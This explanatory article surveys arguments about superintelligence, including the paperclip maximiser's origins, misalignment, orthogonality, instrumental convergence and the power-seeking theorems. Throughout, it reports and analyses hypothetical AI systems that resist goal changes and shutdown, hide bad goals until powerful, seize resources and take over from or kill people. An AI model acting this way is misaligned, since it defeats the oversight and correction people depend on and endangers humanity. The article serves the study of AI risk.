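# Utopian and dystopian accounts of superintelligence and the paperclip maximiser

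## The two pictures of superintelligence and the origin of the paperclip example

A superintelligence is a hypothetical intellect that greatly outperforms the best human minds in practically every field. Writers who expect such machines tend to describe one of two outcomes. In the utopian picture, the machines end disease, poverty and drudgery and bring about abundance, in which goods, health and knowledge become so cheap that scarcity largely ends. In the dystopian picture, they pursue some goal of their own and use up the resources people need to live. The standard example of the dystopian picture is the paperclip maximiser, an imagined superintelligence whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible.

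Nick Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), a six-page conference paper, presents the utopian and dystopian pictures of superintelligence a paragraph apart, though it is easy to assume they belong to rival camps. Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, was then working at Oxford.

### Bostrom's 2003 paper

Bostrom wrote that it was hard to think of any problem a superintelligence could not solve or at least help to solve. With advanced nanotechnology, meaning machinery that builds things molecule by molecule, it could eliminate disease, poverty and environmental destruction. It could give people indefinite lifespans by reversing ageing or by uploading them, which means copying the structure of a brain into a computer. But he warned that its creators might build it to serve only themselves, or that a well-meaning team of programmers might make a big mistake in designing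 its goals. Such a mistake could produce a superintelligence whose goal is to make paperclips, which would turn "first all of earth and then increasing portions of space" into paperclip factories. He also described a subtler failure, a "false utopia" that looks desirable in advance but lacks something essential.

Both outcomes follow from the same premises. Bostrom expected the first superintelligence to be very powerful, quite possibly without a rival, and he thought the step from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence might take days rather than years. Such a machine would achieve more or less any goal it had, so the outcome would depend almost entirely on that goal. He also argued that the goal would not change. An agent judges every option by its current goals, including the option of changing them, so it has no reason to adopt a new goal if doing so would make its current one less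 likely to be achieved. A friendly superintelligence would therefore stay friendly, and one with the goal of making paperclips "would resist with all its might any attempt to alter this goal".

Bostrom limited this argument to machines with a definite, explicitly stated top goal. He noted that humans may not have a top goal at all, and he recommended building superintelligence with one partly so that the argument would apply. Engineers do not build today's language models with an explicit top goal, and whatever goals the models have come from training.

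Bostrom concluded that the way to minimise overall risk was to build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible". He argued that it would be safer for superintelligence to arrive before advanced nanotechnology, which people might use in war or terrorism. If superintelligence is feasible, someone will probably build it, so humanity faces that risk in either order, but a superintelligence that came first could help to contain the dangers of nanotechnology. To illustrate with invented numbers, if nanotechnology has a 10% chance of destroying humanity and superintelligence has a 20% chance, then humanity's chance of surviving both is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%, when nanotechnology comes first. If superintelligence comes first and removes the other danger completely, the chance is 80%. But if hurrying raises the risk from superintelligence above 28%, building it first becomes the more dangerous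 order. Bostrom's conclusion therefore depends heavily on the condition "with great care", and he did not estimate how much time that care would take. He returned to the question of timing in 2026, with explicit calculations.

### The basic terms

Bostrom used the word "superintelligence" strictly. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, does not qualify because it was good only at chess. Corporations and the scientific community can do things no individual can, but they do not qualify either, because they are not integrated enough to count as single intellects. Bostrom pointed out, for example, that nobody can have a real-time conversation with "the scientific community".

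A *final goal* is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an *instrumental goal* is something it wants because it helps achieve another goal. The computer scientist Stuart Russell illustrates this with the line "You can't bring the coffee if you're dead." A robot whose final goal is to deliver coffee has an instrumental reason to stay in working order, even if nobody gave it a wish to survive. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), repeats the line in MIRI's podcast transcript *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on "AI: Racing Toward the Brink"* (2018).

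A *utility function* is a rule that gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. For the paperclip maximiser, that number is the count of paperclips, so a dead planet with a million and one paperclips scores higher than a thriving civilisation with a million. When outcomes are uncertain, in the standard theory the agent multiplies each outcome's number by its probability, adds up the results, and chooses the action with the largest total. Given a choice between 1,000 paperclips for certain and an even chance of 3,000 or none, the maximiser takes the gamble, because half of 3,000 is 1,500.

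*Alignment* means making an AI system's goals and behaviour fit what people want from it. Yudkowsky gives a modest example, an AI that cures Alzheimer's disease without destroying the rest of the world, and an ambitious one, an AI that does the right thing and brings about a happy intergalactic civilisation. The word came into use after Bostrom's 2003 paper, which he now describes as being about "what is now called the AI alignment problem".

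The *orthogonality thesis* is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Bostrom illustrated it in a 2014 passage that appears in Hot Air's *You should be terrified of superintelligent machines* (2014). He argued that an intelligent alien would probably have motives to do with food, injury or offspring, because it evolved. An AI need not have such motives, and there is "nothing paradoxical" about one whose only goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay. The thesis covers only which minds are possible, not how likely people are to build them. In its weakest form it is not very controversial. When Yudkowsky challenged the economist Bryan Caplan to say which of his premises he denied, Caplan (2016) readily agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice", though he found the rest of the wording too full of jargon to judge.

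People who first meet the thesis often feel that a clever enough machine would see how silly paperclips are. Keith Henson raised a version of this objection on an email list in 2004. He suggested that a machine that thought about what paperclips are for might branch out into report covers, which hold papers together better, and then into magnetic media. Yudkowsky (2004) replied in *Re: Ethics was In defense of physics*, "What does it matter so long as there are paperclips?" Henson was treating paperclips as an instrumental goal, a means of keeping papers together, but they are the maximiser's final goal, so the question of what they are for does not come up.

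*Instrumental convergence* is the claim that agents with very different final goals tend to seek the same means, such as resources and survival. A machine whose goal is to calculate digits of pi needs computers and electricity, and so does one whose goal is to cure cancer. Neither can finish if someone switches it off. In the version Caplan quotes, Yudkowsky applies this to people by saying that the maximiser does not hate you but has a use for your atoms.

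An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. An asteroid impact that killed everyone would be one, and so would a worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow. A plague that killed a third of humanity would not be one if the survivors could rebuild.

### Who thought of the paperclips

Nobody has settled who first chose paperclips for the example. When Sam Harris asked on the 2018 podcast whether it came from Bostrom, Yudkowsky answered "As far as I know, it's me", but then said it could still have been Bostrom.

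The earliest known post to use the example is one Yudkowsky sent on 11 March 2003 to the Extropians, an email list for people interested in radically extending human life and abilities. He mentioned "pure computational intelligence devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips" in passing and did not introduce it as a new idea. Bostrom presented his paper at a conference in Baden-Baden, held from 28 July to 2 August 2003, and put it on his website within days. The gap of nearly five months is weak evidence of who thought of the example first, since Bostrom must have written the paper before the conference, perhaps well before.

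This chronology relies on a non-exhaustive archive search by an AI model, which a user posted in a forum comment. The comment gives June 2004 as the earliest mention of paperclips on SL4, a list Yudkowsky founded, but his reply to Henson went to that list on 15 February 2004, so the search may have missed other messages too. Yudkowsky remembers an older and more detailed post, and according to the comment he offered $200 in February 2023 to anyone who could find it. The commenter found no sign that anyone had.

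Later writers disagree about whether the paperclip example came from Bostrom or Yudkowsky. *The Misfit Prodigy*, a chapter on Bostrom's career (Ough 2025), credits Bostrom. Volunteer editors of the wiki on LessWrong, a discussion site that Yudkowsky started, first wrote that Bostrom had described the idea, then that it came up in conversations between the two men, and finally that Yudkowsky mentioned it first. Bostrom's reference list includes two works by Yudkowsky but no source for the example. Both men belonged to the Extropians and, Ough reports, often corresponded, so either could have picked it up from the other in an email that isn't in any public archive. The question will stay open unless an earlier message turns up.

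### Two readings of the example

The dispute over credit matters because the two men meant different things. On the common reading of Bostrom's version, programmers specify the wrong goal and the machine pursues exactly that goal. This is called *outer misalignment*. A familiar example is King Midas, who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and got his wish.

In the MIRI transcript, Yudkowsky says he meant the example to describe an AI that ends up with a "randomly rolled utility function" whose maximum happens to be a tiny molecular shape resembling a paperclip. He complains that retelling turned this into a story about a paperclip factory whose AI takes over the universe. He says the first general AI will come from a laboratory dedicated to building one, and that the people there "are not dumb enough" to tell it to make paperclips and will ask for something sensible. According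 to him, the hard part is getting any particular goal into the system and keeping it there. *Inner misalignment* occurs when training leaves a system with a goal other than the one its designers specified.

To mark the difference, the wiki's editors renamed the idea. The entry was still called "Paperclip Maximizer" in September 2020, but by April 2023 it had become the Alignment Forum's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*. A squiggle is a molecular shape that no one would think a company had ordered. The squiggles are tiny because, if every object scores one point, an AI scores the most by making each object as small as it can be and still count.

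The texts from 2003 do not divide as neatly as the later labels do. Bostrom wrote of a mistake in designing the goal system, which could happen without anyone asking for paperclips. Yudkowsky did not explain in his March post where the machine's goal came from, so his claim about the original meaning rests on what he said fifteen years later. The wiki's editors seem to have noticed this, because they replaced "The originally intended lesson was" with wording that attributes the claim to Yudkowsky's later statements.

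Some evidence from the time supports Yudkowsky's account. In May 2003, two months before Bostrom's talk, he was arguing about an AI that would learn to value human happiness from faces, voices and body language, with experts in human behaviour as its trainers. His objection survives in a reply by Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin. Hibbard (2003), in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, quotes him as saying that "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins" would satisfy such a system just as well. Yudkowsky added that the system would seem to work until it had the physical power to replace people with mannequins. So he was already worried that sensible trainers could end up with tiny worthless objects. Even this case fits both labels, though, since one can say either that the system learned the wrong thing or that smiling faces were the wrong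 thing to teach.

The remedy depends on how a system comes to have a bad goal. If the danger is a badly worded goal, more careful wording helps, and so might Bostrom's suggestion of having the superintelligence work out what people meant by a request. If training can instil a goal that nobody wrote down, better wording will not prevent that, and developers need some way to check what a system has learned.

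### How the example spread

For about a decade, the paperclip example circulated mainly among people who already followed the subject of superintelligence. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson used it on his blog in May 2012, remarking that calling the maximiser a psychopath makes no more sense than calling a nuclear weapon one, since human norms never applied to it.

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* brought the idea to general readers in 2014. Ough recounts that Elon Musk and Bill Gates praised the book, and that Sam Altman, who later became head of OpenAI, called it the best thing he had seen on the risks of AI. Newspapers and magazines repeated the paperclip example, usually as a story about bad instructions. Chen (2014), in *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?*, summarised the story as one in which a harmless goal and "bad programming" lead to the end of the human race. In Ough's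 retelling, the AI's task is to raise the output of a paperclip factory, a detail that is not in the 2003 paper.

By 2017, many people knew the paperclip example without having read the argument behind it. That year the game designer Frank Lantz released *Universal Paperclips*, a browser game in which the player is the maximiser. According to Rhizome's review *Bostrom's Basilisk*, the player begins by clicking a button marked "Make Paperclip", spends the proceeds on machines that do the clicking, then plays the stock market and launches advertising drones called HypnoDrones, and finally converts the universe into a paperclip factory.

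### The kinds of evidence

The paperclip story's fame does not make it good evidence, and people who defend or attack the two pictures have also drawn on theorems, experiments and incidents. The story is a thought experiment. It can show that great intelligence and worthless goals are compatible, but not how often they would occur together. Mathematicians have proved theorems about when agents seek resources and power. These hold for any agent that meets their assumptions, but whether real AI systems do so remains open. Experiments and incidents show how present AI systems behave in particular conditions, and applying those findings to a superintelligence requires a further argument.

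On the utopian side, economic data can show whether AI is already making research faster or goods cheaper, but not who would share in the output of a machine that does not yet exist. Cost-benefit calculations work out which policy follows from a given set of probabilities and values, so they are only as reliable as those inputs. Surveys record what experts and the public believe, not whether they are right. Historians and social critics have traced both pictures to older religious and political ideas and to the interests of the companies that repeat them. These origins can explain why people find the pictures persuasive, but they do not show that the predictions are false.

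## The paperclip argument as a thought experiment

Told in a sentence, the paperclip story sounds like a joke about a machine that takes an order too far. As an argument it has five premises:

1. Intelligence does not fix goals, so a superintelligence could have making paperclips as its final goal.
2. That goal has no point of satisfaction. However many paperclips exist, one more is better.
3. More resources yield more paperclips.
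4. The superintelligence can overpower anyone who resists it.
5. People use resources that could go into paperclips, and they could interfere with the work.

If all five hold, the maximiser has reason to take what people need to live and to stop them getting in its way, and it has the power to do both.

The paperclip story illustrates the orthogonality thesis, that an agent's intelligence does not determine its goals. A reader who finds no contradiction in the story has some reason to think a superintelligence could want only to make paperclips. The story also illustrates how an agent can turn resources into more of what it wants, since paperclips are made of matter and a planet contains a lot of it. But the storyteller stipulates the open-ended goal of making "as many as possible", so the story gives no reason to expect such a goal in a real system.

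Yudkowsky gave separate reasons in a 2024 Twitter thread. He wrote that if OpenAI built an AI that escaped to the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call that a failure and build another. He also argued that if training produces a goal with a hundred pieces, there will probably be at least one that a little more energy can always satisfy a little better. The point about companies is fair but incomplete, because companies also want systems that stop when the job is done, and a coding assistant that never finished would be a failure too.

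The thought experiment also depends on the machine being able to overpower resistance. IEET, a think tank on emerging technology, explains in a commentary on Bostrom's 2014 book that a small error in the goal becomes catastrophic because the AI has a "decisive strategic advantage" over every other intelligence. Without that lead, people might be able to correct the error. In 2003, Bostrom gave a reason to expect such a lead. He thought a superintelligence would quickly develop any technology that people could then foresee, including weapons "probably capable of safely disarming a nuclear power". MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) adds that transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire, and that AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go, went from knowing nothing about the game to surpassing every human player in three days. But Go has fixed rules and a program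 can play itself millions of times, which is not true of war or manufacturing, so the example is better evidence about the speed of learning than about power.

A paperclip maximiser might act against people because they use resources and because they can interfere with it. The second reason holds only while people can still threaten the machine, perhaps by building a rival. Once it can safely ignore everyone, that reason fades and the argument depends on the resources people use.

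### Why a limited goal may not help

An obvious fix, asking for fewer paperclips, may not make the AI stop. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considered an AI whose task is to make exactly one million. Even after it counts them and gets the right number, it cannot be completely sure, because its memory may be false or it may have "merely hallucinated making the million paperclips". If the count is all that matters to it, it has no reason to stop when another check would make it slightly more certain. So it keeps building, perhaps adding better sensors or more computers to search its reasoning for errors.

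Bostrom called this infrastructure profusion. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, considers an AI told to make only ten paperclips and reaches the same result. A LessWrong post, *The flaw in the paperclip maximizer thought experiment*, concludes that nobody knows how to ask for ten paperclips "and get anything other than a massacre".

An example with invented numbers shows how the argument works and where it can fail. Suppose the AI scores 1 if there are exactly a million paperclips and 0 otherwise, and after its first count it puts the chance of an error at one in a thousand. Its expected score is 0.999. If each recheck, with any repairs, cuts the chance of error to a tenth of what it was, the expected score rises to 0.9999, then to 0.99999. The gains shrink, but rechecking loses no points, so the AI keeps going. Suppose instead that each recheck deducts a millionth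 of a point. The third recheck is still worthwhile because it adds nine millionths to the expected score before the deduction. The fourth would add only nine tenths of a millionth, so the AI stops after the third.

The runaway checking therefore happens only if the AI gives no weight to the resources it uses. Bostrom's example shows that limiting the number of paperclips is not enough, but the LessWrong post draws a stronger conclusion from the ten-paperclip version.

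Adding a penalty is difficult because someone has to define what it covers. An AI penalised for its own checks might build a second machine whose checks don't count against it. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about an AI that settles for any good enough result. Building a machine that never settles is also a good enough result, and for a lazy agent with helpers available it "might be the most lazy thing they could do". Such an agent has no particular reason to take over the planet or to avoid doing so.

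### The dispute over single goals

The whole argument may depend on the machine caring about only one thing. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, raised this kind of objection in an essay published on 26 January 2026. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, recommended the essay more for its remedies than its warnings.

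In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", perhaps 50 million of them, and says it would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if it chose to. He doubts the usual argument that it would choose to, which holds that an AI trained on many different tasks learns that power helps with all of them, and then seeks power everywhere. He says pessimists have mistaken a vague argument about incentives for proof. One of the argument's hidden assumptions, he says, is that AI models are "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal".

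In his account, models first learn from human writing and absorb from it a wide range of humanlike motivations, or "personas". Later training mostly selects among these rather than installing a new goal. It can also teach a model how to carry out a task, so the model does not have to work out its methods from its goal alone.

MIRI answered by posting a passage from Yudkowsky, who explained that writers described a superintelligence with one goal because the reasoning is easier to follow. A superintelligence with goals for both paperclips and staples, or for a hundred things, would have a longer utility function, with terms that level off at different rates, but he wrote that the result would be exactly the same. The blogger thezvi reproduced the passage in *On The Adolescence of Technology* and called Amodei's description a straw man.

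Neither man worked through a case, but an invented one can test the reply. Suppose an AI divides R units of matter between paperclips and staples so as to maximise

p + 30 ln(1 + s)

where p is the matter that goes to paperclips, s is the matter that goes to staples, and ln is the natural logarithm, which keeps rising but ever more slowly. Each unit of paperclips adds 1 point. The first unit of staples adds about 21 points, the 29th adds slightly more than 1, and the 30th adds slightly less than 1. So the AI gives staples 29 units and puts the rest into paperclips, whether R is 100 or 1,000,000. With 100 units, staples get 29% of the matter and the AI seems to have two interests. With a million they get 0.0029%, and it looks like a paperclip maximiser.

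Adding a third term, 30 ln(1 + h), where h is the matter that goes to human welfare, gives human welfare 29 units too, by the same arithmetic.

| Goals | Matter available | Paperclips | Staples | Human welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paperclips and staples | 100 | 71 | 29 | 0 |
| Paperclips and staples | 1,000,000 | 999,971 | 29 | 0 |
| With human welfare added | 100 | 42 | 29 | 29 |
| With human welfare added | 1,000,000 | 999,942 | 29 | 29 |

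Yudkowsky is right that adding staples as a goal does nothing for people. A term for human welfare does protect them, even if another goal takes nearly everything, provided that they can live on 29 units. If they need 40, they still die. The outcome depends on whether the term exists and how much matter it secures, and the number of goals doesn't determine either of these.

The result also depends on the shapes of the terms. If paperclips also brought diminishing returns, so that the AI maximised 60 ln(1 + p) + 30 ln(1 + h), about a third of the matter would go to human welfare at any scale, or 333,333 units out of a million. Nobody knows what shapes the terms would have in a real system, or whether a sum of terms would describe it.

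Yudkowsky expects the same result however many goals the machine has, and his reason also depends on whether the human term is among them. He wrote that the only "load-bearing idea" is that none of the machine's goals is a universe full of beings who enjoy life and care about each other. He put the chance that a hundred uncontrolled goals would include that one at roughly zero, and compared it to the chance of monkeys typing Shakespeare. He added that monkeys that followed the letter patterns of English would be vastly more likely to succeed but would still fail. This was his answer to people who expect models trained on human text to end up with human values.

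Amodei and Yudkowsky disagree mainly about what training on human writing does. Amodei thinks it leaves models with humanlike motives, while Yudkowsky thinks it only slightly improves a negligible chance. The monkey analogy illustrates Yudkowsky's estimate but does not support it. Developers train a model, test it and train it again, whereas nobody corrects a monkey's typing. That process may also fail, but experiments on current models provide some evidence about whether it does.

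Thezvi also defends instrumental convergence, which mathematicians have tried to prove under stated assumptions. He argues that even an AI that followed rules or cultivated virtues would find reasons to acquire power. He expects a sufficiently advanced AI to "get over" its psychological complexity and act optimally, and says that people who become very advanced in one field do the same within it. But a chess grandmaster whose play has no quirks may still have plenty away from the board, so it is hard to say how well the comparison supports his prediction.

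### Knowing what people meant and caring about it

Many people object that a superintelligence would be too clever to get a request so badly wrong. *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation* considers an AI that tries to make people happy by forcibly rewiring their brains to enjoy sitting in bottles of dopamine. Most people would think a person who suggested this was insane, so the essay questions the "strange definition of 'intelligence'" that lets a superintelligence suggest it.

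The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini developed a more specific version in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (2023). A language agent is a program built around a language model, with its goals, plans and memories written in ordinary language. Its designers can state what they want in words instead of translating it into a numerical formula, a step that tends to introduce loopholes. The agent can use the model's common sense to interpret the request, so it would not take a request for paperclips to mean that anyone wanted the oceans turned into them.

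The standard reply is that an AI can know what its designers meant without caring about it. In his 2014 book, Bostrom granted that the AI "may indeed understand that this is not what we meant". But its final goal is whatever its designers actually built in, which may not include doing what they meant. Yudkowsky compares this to human evolution. Natural selection shaped people to leave surviving children, yet people who know this still use contraception, because knowing what a process selected for does not make them want it.

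*Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, a reply to the dopamine objection, applies the distinction to that case. The AI that Yudkowsky fears could learn correctly from people's protests that they hate the plan, and still carry it out. It does not believe itself infallible or ignore the protests.

This reply defeats the general claim that intelligence guarantees good behaviour. It is weaker against Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, because a language agent's goal is the instruction itself, and understanding the instruction is part of pursuing it. Bostrom's AI already has its final goal by the time it understands what people meant, so it has no reason to change. Language models, however, learn what people usually mean from text before developers train them to act on instructions, so developers can use that understanding when they set the goal. *Varieties of Doom* makes this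 argument against Bostrom, saying that AIs will probably understand what people mean by their goals before they become superintelligent. A commenter correctly answered that Bostrom's passage already allows for understanding, but this does not address when the understanding develops.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's argument works best against outer misalignment. It is weaker if training has left the system with some other goal, because the system may then understand an instruction perfectly and have no reason to follow it.

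In *Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality*, Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon (2022) take the complaint about intelligence further, claiming that the argument uses the word in two senses. In their view, the premise that AI will outgrow human control requires *general intelligence*, the broad kind people have, which includes the ability to think about which goals are worth pursuing. The orthogonality thesis requires only *instrumental intelligence*, meaning skill at finding means to a given end. The conclusion doesn't follow if the premises use different senses of the word, and they say that at least one premise is false if both use the same sense.

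Bostrom's definition gives Müller and Cannon some support, because it includes "general wisdom" among the things at which a superintelligence outperforms people. But a defender of the paperclip argument can keep to the instrumental sense of intelligence throughout. Designing weapons, running factories and deceiving opponents all involve finding means to ends, so a machine that was superb at them could be beyond anyone's control even if it never questioned its goals. To rule this out, Müller and Cannon would need to show that nothing can be that good at science and strategy without reflecting on its goals, and that the reflection would change them. Bostrom thought a superintelligence might surpass people in the quality of its moral thinking and still depend on its designers for its original motivations. Müller and Cannon accept that badly designed or badly used instrumental AI could do very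 significant damage.

### Whether it would spare the Earth

Some technological optimists accept that a superintelligence might not care about people but still expect it to leave them alone, since the Earth is a tiny part of the solar system. Yudkowsky wrote his 2024 thread to answer them. He imagined a superintelligence that builds a Dyson sphere, a shell of solar collectors around the Sun. The Earth receives only about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light, so leaving a gap for it would reduce the energy the machine collects by that fraction. Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, then had about $170 billion, and the same fraction of his fortune is about $77. Yudkowsky argued that Arnault's wealth is no reason to expect him to send you $77 unless he also wants to.

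Selling something to the machine might not work either. Economists since David Ricardo have known that two countries can both gain from trade even when one of them is better at producing everything. In Yudkowsky's example, two countries each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Trading cuts the more productive country's labour from 26 hours to 25, and the other's from 50 to 45. But the calculation assumes that both countries go on existing. It shows that they do better by trading than by ignoring each other, but not whether the stronger country would do even better by taking the other's land. Useful work may also be worth less than the worker's upkeep, as was often the case for horses after cars arrived.

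Matthew Barnett, who writes on the economics of AI, objected in the comments that taking people's land or atoms also has drawbacks, because people fight back when they learn of the plan. Another commenter replied that Yudkowsky expects the machine to develop technology that lets it ignore or kill people using fewer resources than it would need to trade with them. The dispute about trade therefore depends on whether the machine can overpower resistance and how many resources that would take.

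Other commenters, citing the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, said that a superintelligence might care a little about what happens to people. Arnault has given around $100 million to charity, so a prediction that he would spare a little for the less fortunate would have been right. Others answered that he gives for his own purposes, and that countless other claimants could ask a superintelligence for the same favour. But people already exist and would have created the machine, which sets them apart from most claimants.

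The invented example shows that caring "a little" about people can mean different things. An AI that maximises p + 30 ln(1 + h) cares only slightly about people by the time it has a million units, yet it still gives them 29. An AI that maximises p + 0.9h gives them nothing at any scale, even though it values matter spent on people at nine-tenths of matter spent on paperclips, because each unit spent on paperclips always adds more to the total.

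How much a machine would give up by sparing people also depends on what it has to preserve. *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, on the website of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, estimates that eight billion human bodies need 800 gigawatts, or about 100 watts each, which is about five millionths of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Leaving the planet habitable is harder. A gap in the solar collectors around the Sun would have to follow the Earth along its orbit, and waste heat from the other collectors could cook the planet. The machine would also start out on Earth, and would lose time if it did not use the oceans for cooling and the crust for building material. A machine that cared enough about people would still spare them despite these losses.

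### The case without paperclips

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares, who is MIRI's president, restate the case without relying on paperclips. Engineers make a modern model by adjusting billions of numbers until its behaviour improves, rather than by writing it line by line. The book calls this growing an AI, and nobody can tell from the numbers what goals the model has ended up with. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training a system to succeed at hard tasks also trains it to pursue goals persistently, but those goals may not be the ones its makers intended. They again compare this to evolution, which shaped people to seek energy-rich food, yet people went on to invent sweeteners with almost no calories.

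The argument therefore doesn't depend on a bad instruction. The superintelligence in the book has a complicated set of odd preferences that nobody chose, and it need not be simple or single-minded. The authors then ask whether keeping people alive and free would be the best way to satisfy any of those preferences. According to the book's *Resources for Chapter 5*, people are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem, and an AI is unlikely to care about them even a little. A machine that liked grateful messages, for example, could produce them with fewer resources than it would need to look after eight billion people who might write them. Of the original five premises, the book keeps those about resources, power and human interference largely unchanged, but it replaces the chosen goal with a prediction about what training produces.

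Basing the argument on what training will do makes it stronger, because it no longer depends on somebody wanting too many paperclips. But it also leaves more to prove, since a prediction about training can be wrong, while a thought experiment can simply stipulate a goal. Evolution is a single example, and it worked very differently from AI training. Developers at least try to inspect what an AI wants and correct it during training, but nothing did this for humans as they evolved.

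Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that the AI safety community offers no standard argument to respond to, and they treat the book as the closest substitute. They wrote the essay for Mechanize, an AI company, and report that its critics say its work will destroy the world, so they have a stake in the debate. The charge in their title has some merit, because if a dangerous AI would behave well until it was powerful enough to stop pretending, good behaviour today is only weak evidence against the theory. But the claim that training often leaves systems with goals nobody intended can be tested, since researchers can look for such goals in systems too weak to take over.

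### What a thought experiment can establish

The paperclip maximiser is a good counterexample to the claims that any sufficiently intelligent machine must be kind and that a machine without hatred could not hurt anyone. It would remain one even if nobody ever built anything like it, because a single coherent example is enough to refute a universal claim.

Judging how likely the story is, and not just whether it is possible, requires estimating the probability of each premise, and small doubts add up. If each of the five premises has a 90% chance of being true given the earlier ones, the chance that all five hold is 0.9 to the fifth power, or about 59%. If each has a 60% chance, the result is about 8%. Two people who agree that the story is coherent can therefore disagree widely about how likely it is.

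Even a correct figure of this kind would not be the probability of catastrophe, because catastrophe could happen in other ways. Amodei rejects the idea that disaster is inevitable, or even probable, from first principles, but he considers it a real risk. He suggests that an AI might conclude that it is in a video game and must defeat all the other players to win, or might decide that people deserve to die because they eat animals. Neither AI would be seeking resources for an endless goal, so someone who rejects the paperclip argument could still have reason to fear both.

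## Formal results on whether AI agents would seek resources and power

The paperclip maximiser seeks resources because the story gives it a goal that always requires more of them. Whether AI agents with other goals would also seek resources is a separate question, which writers have tried to answer first with informal arguments and then with theorems.

In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a 2008 lecture, the American computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2009) predicted that a sufficiently powerful chess robot would try to stop people switching it off, copy itself onto other machines and steal resources, like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". Nobody would have to program any of this, because staying switched on and having more computing power both help a robot win at chess. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) called such tendencies drives and expected them in advanced AI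 of any design "unless explicitly counteracted".

The argument depends on the agent maximising a utility function, and Omohundro gave a reason to expect that it would. Suppose an agent prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. It will drive in circles without ending up better off, and a rival who notices could charge it for each trip. Omohundro expected a self-improving AI to look for every weakness of this kind and remove it. Bostrom was less sure, pointing out that an agent with inconsistent beliefs loses little if it never meets anyone who would exploit them. Most of the theorems simply assume that the agent maximises a utility function.

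In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) turned Omohundro's idea into the instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that some things "would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized" across many different final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom lists survival, keeping one's present goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. Even a superintelligence that cared only about its home planet could use the rest of the universe, by turning distant matter into computers to plan for the planet and defences to guard it.

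Bostrom also described exceptions. Expansion may not be worthwhile for an agent that lacks the technology to expand efficiently, or for one whose rivals are equally powerful or have already taken everything. An AI agent that can copy itself may not value the survival of any particular copy.

### From useful to catastrophic

Bostrom's definition moves in a single sentence from what would help an agent to what the agent is likely to do. The philosopher David Thorstad thinks this hides most of the difficulty. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims:

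1. Some things, such as power, would help agents to achieve a wide range of goals.
2. A wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
3. They would pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

An argument that power is useful does not establish how far an agent would go to get it, because that depends on what else the agent values. Thorstad, for example, says money would help with many of his goals, and he hopes his employer will keep paying him. But he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Similarly, very few people want to rule the world, and not only because they fear failure.

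The dystopian account depends on the claim about catastrophe. Defenders can reply that an AI might have none of Thorstad's scruples, but then they need a reason to expect this.

### Counting goals

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to replace intuitions about power with a proof. They used a standard model called a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions that move an agent between them, and a reward for each state. The agent follows an optimal policy, a rule for choosing actions that earns the highest total reward, usually with later rewards counting for less.

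A small example shows how the proof works. An AI must choose between two doors. One leads to shutdown, and the other lets it choose among three other outcomes. Every outcome is permanent, and the AI is patient, so only the final outcome matters to it. Suppose its preferences are random, with each of the four outcomes equally likely to be its favourite. Three of the four are behind the second door, so the AI avoids shutdown three times in four. With 99 outcomes behind that door, it would avoid shutdown 99 times in 100.

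The theorem does not require rewards to be assigned at random. Take any four different rewards, such as 10, 6, 3 and 0. There are 24 ways to assign them to the four outcomes. Shutdown gets the 10 in six of these, and A, B or C gets it in the other 18. So even if shutdown has the highest reward for a particular AI, three-quarters of the possible rearrangements of its rewards would lead it to choose the option that leads to A, B or C.

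Turner and colleagues proved a general version. Suppose the possibilities that one choice leads to include a copy of those that another leads to, and the agent cannot reach either set any other way. Then at least as many rearrangements of the rewards favour the larger set as favour the smaller one. This is the sense in which "most" goals favour keeping options open. Models usually represent shutdown as a state with no exits, so fewer rearrangements tend to favour it.

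They defined power as the average score an agent could achieve from its position across many possible goals. If each reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the average at shutdown is 1/2, because the agent has to accept whatever reward is there. Just behind the open door the average is 3/4, because the agent can choose the highest of three such rewards. Power in this sense means being in a good position to get what one wants, which need not involve control over anyone else.

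The proof assumes a finite number of states, rewards that depend only on the state, and an agent that always finds the best plan. It does not deal with people, though Thorstad quotes a passage in which Turner and colleagues conjecture, without proving it, that patient agents would tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment".

### Whether the count predicts behaviour

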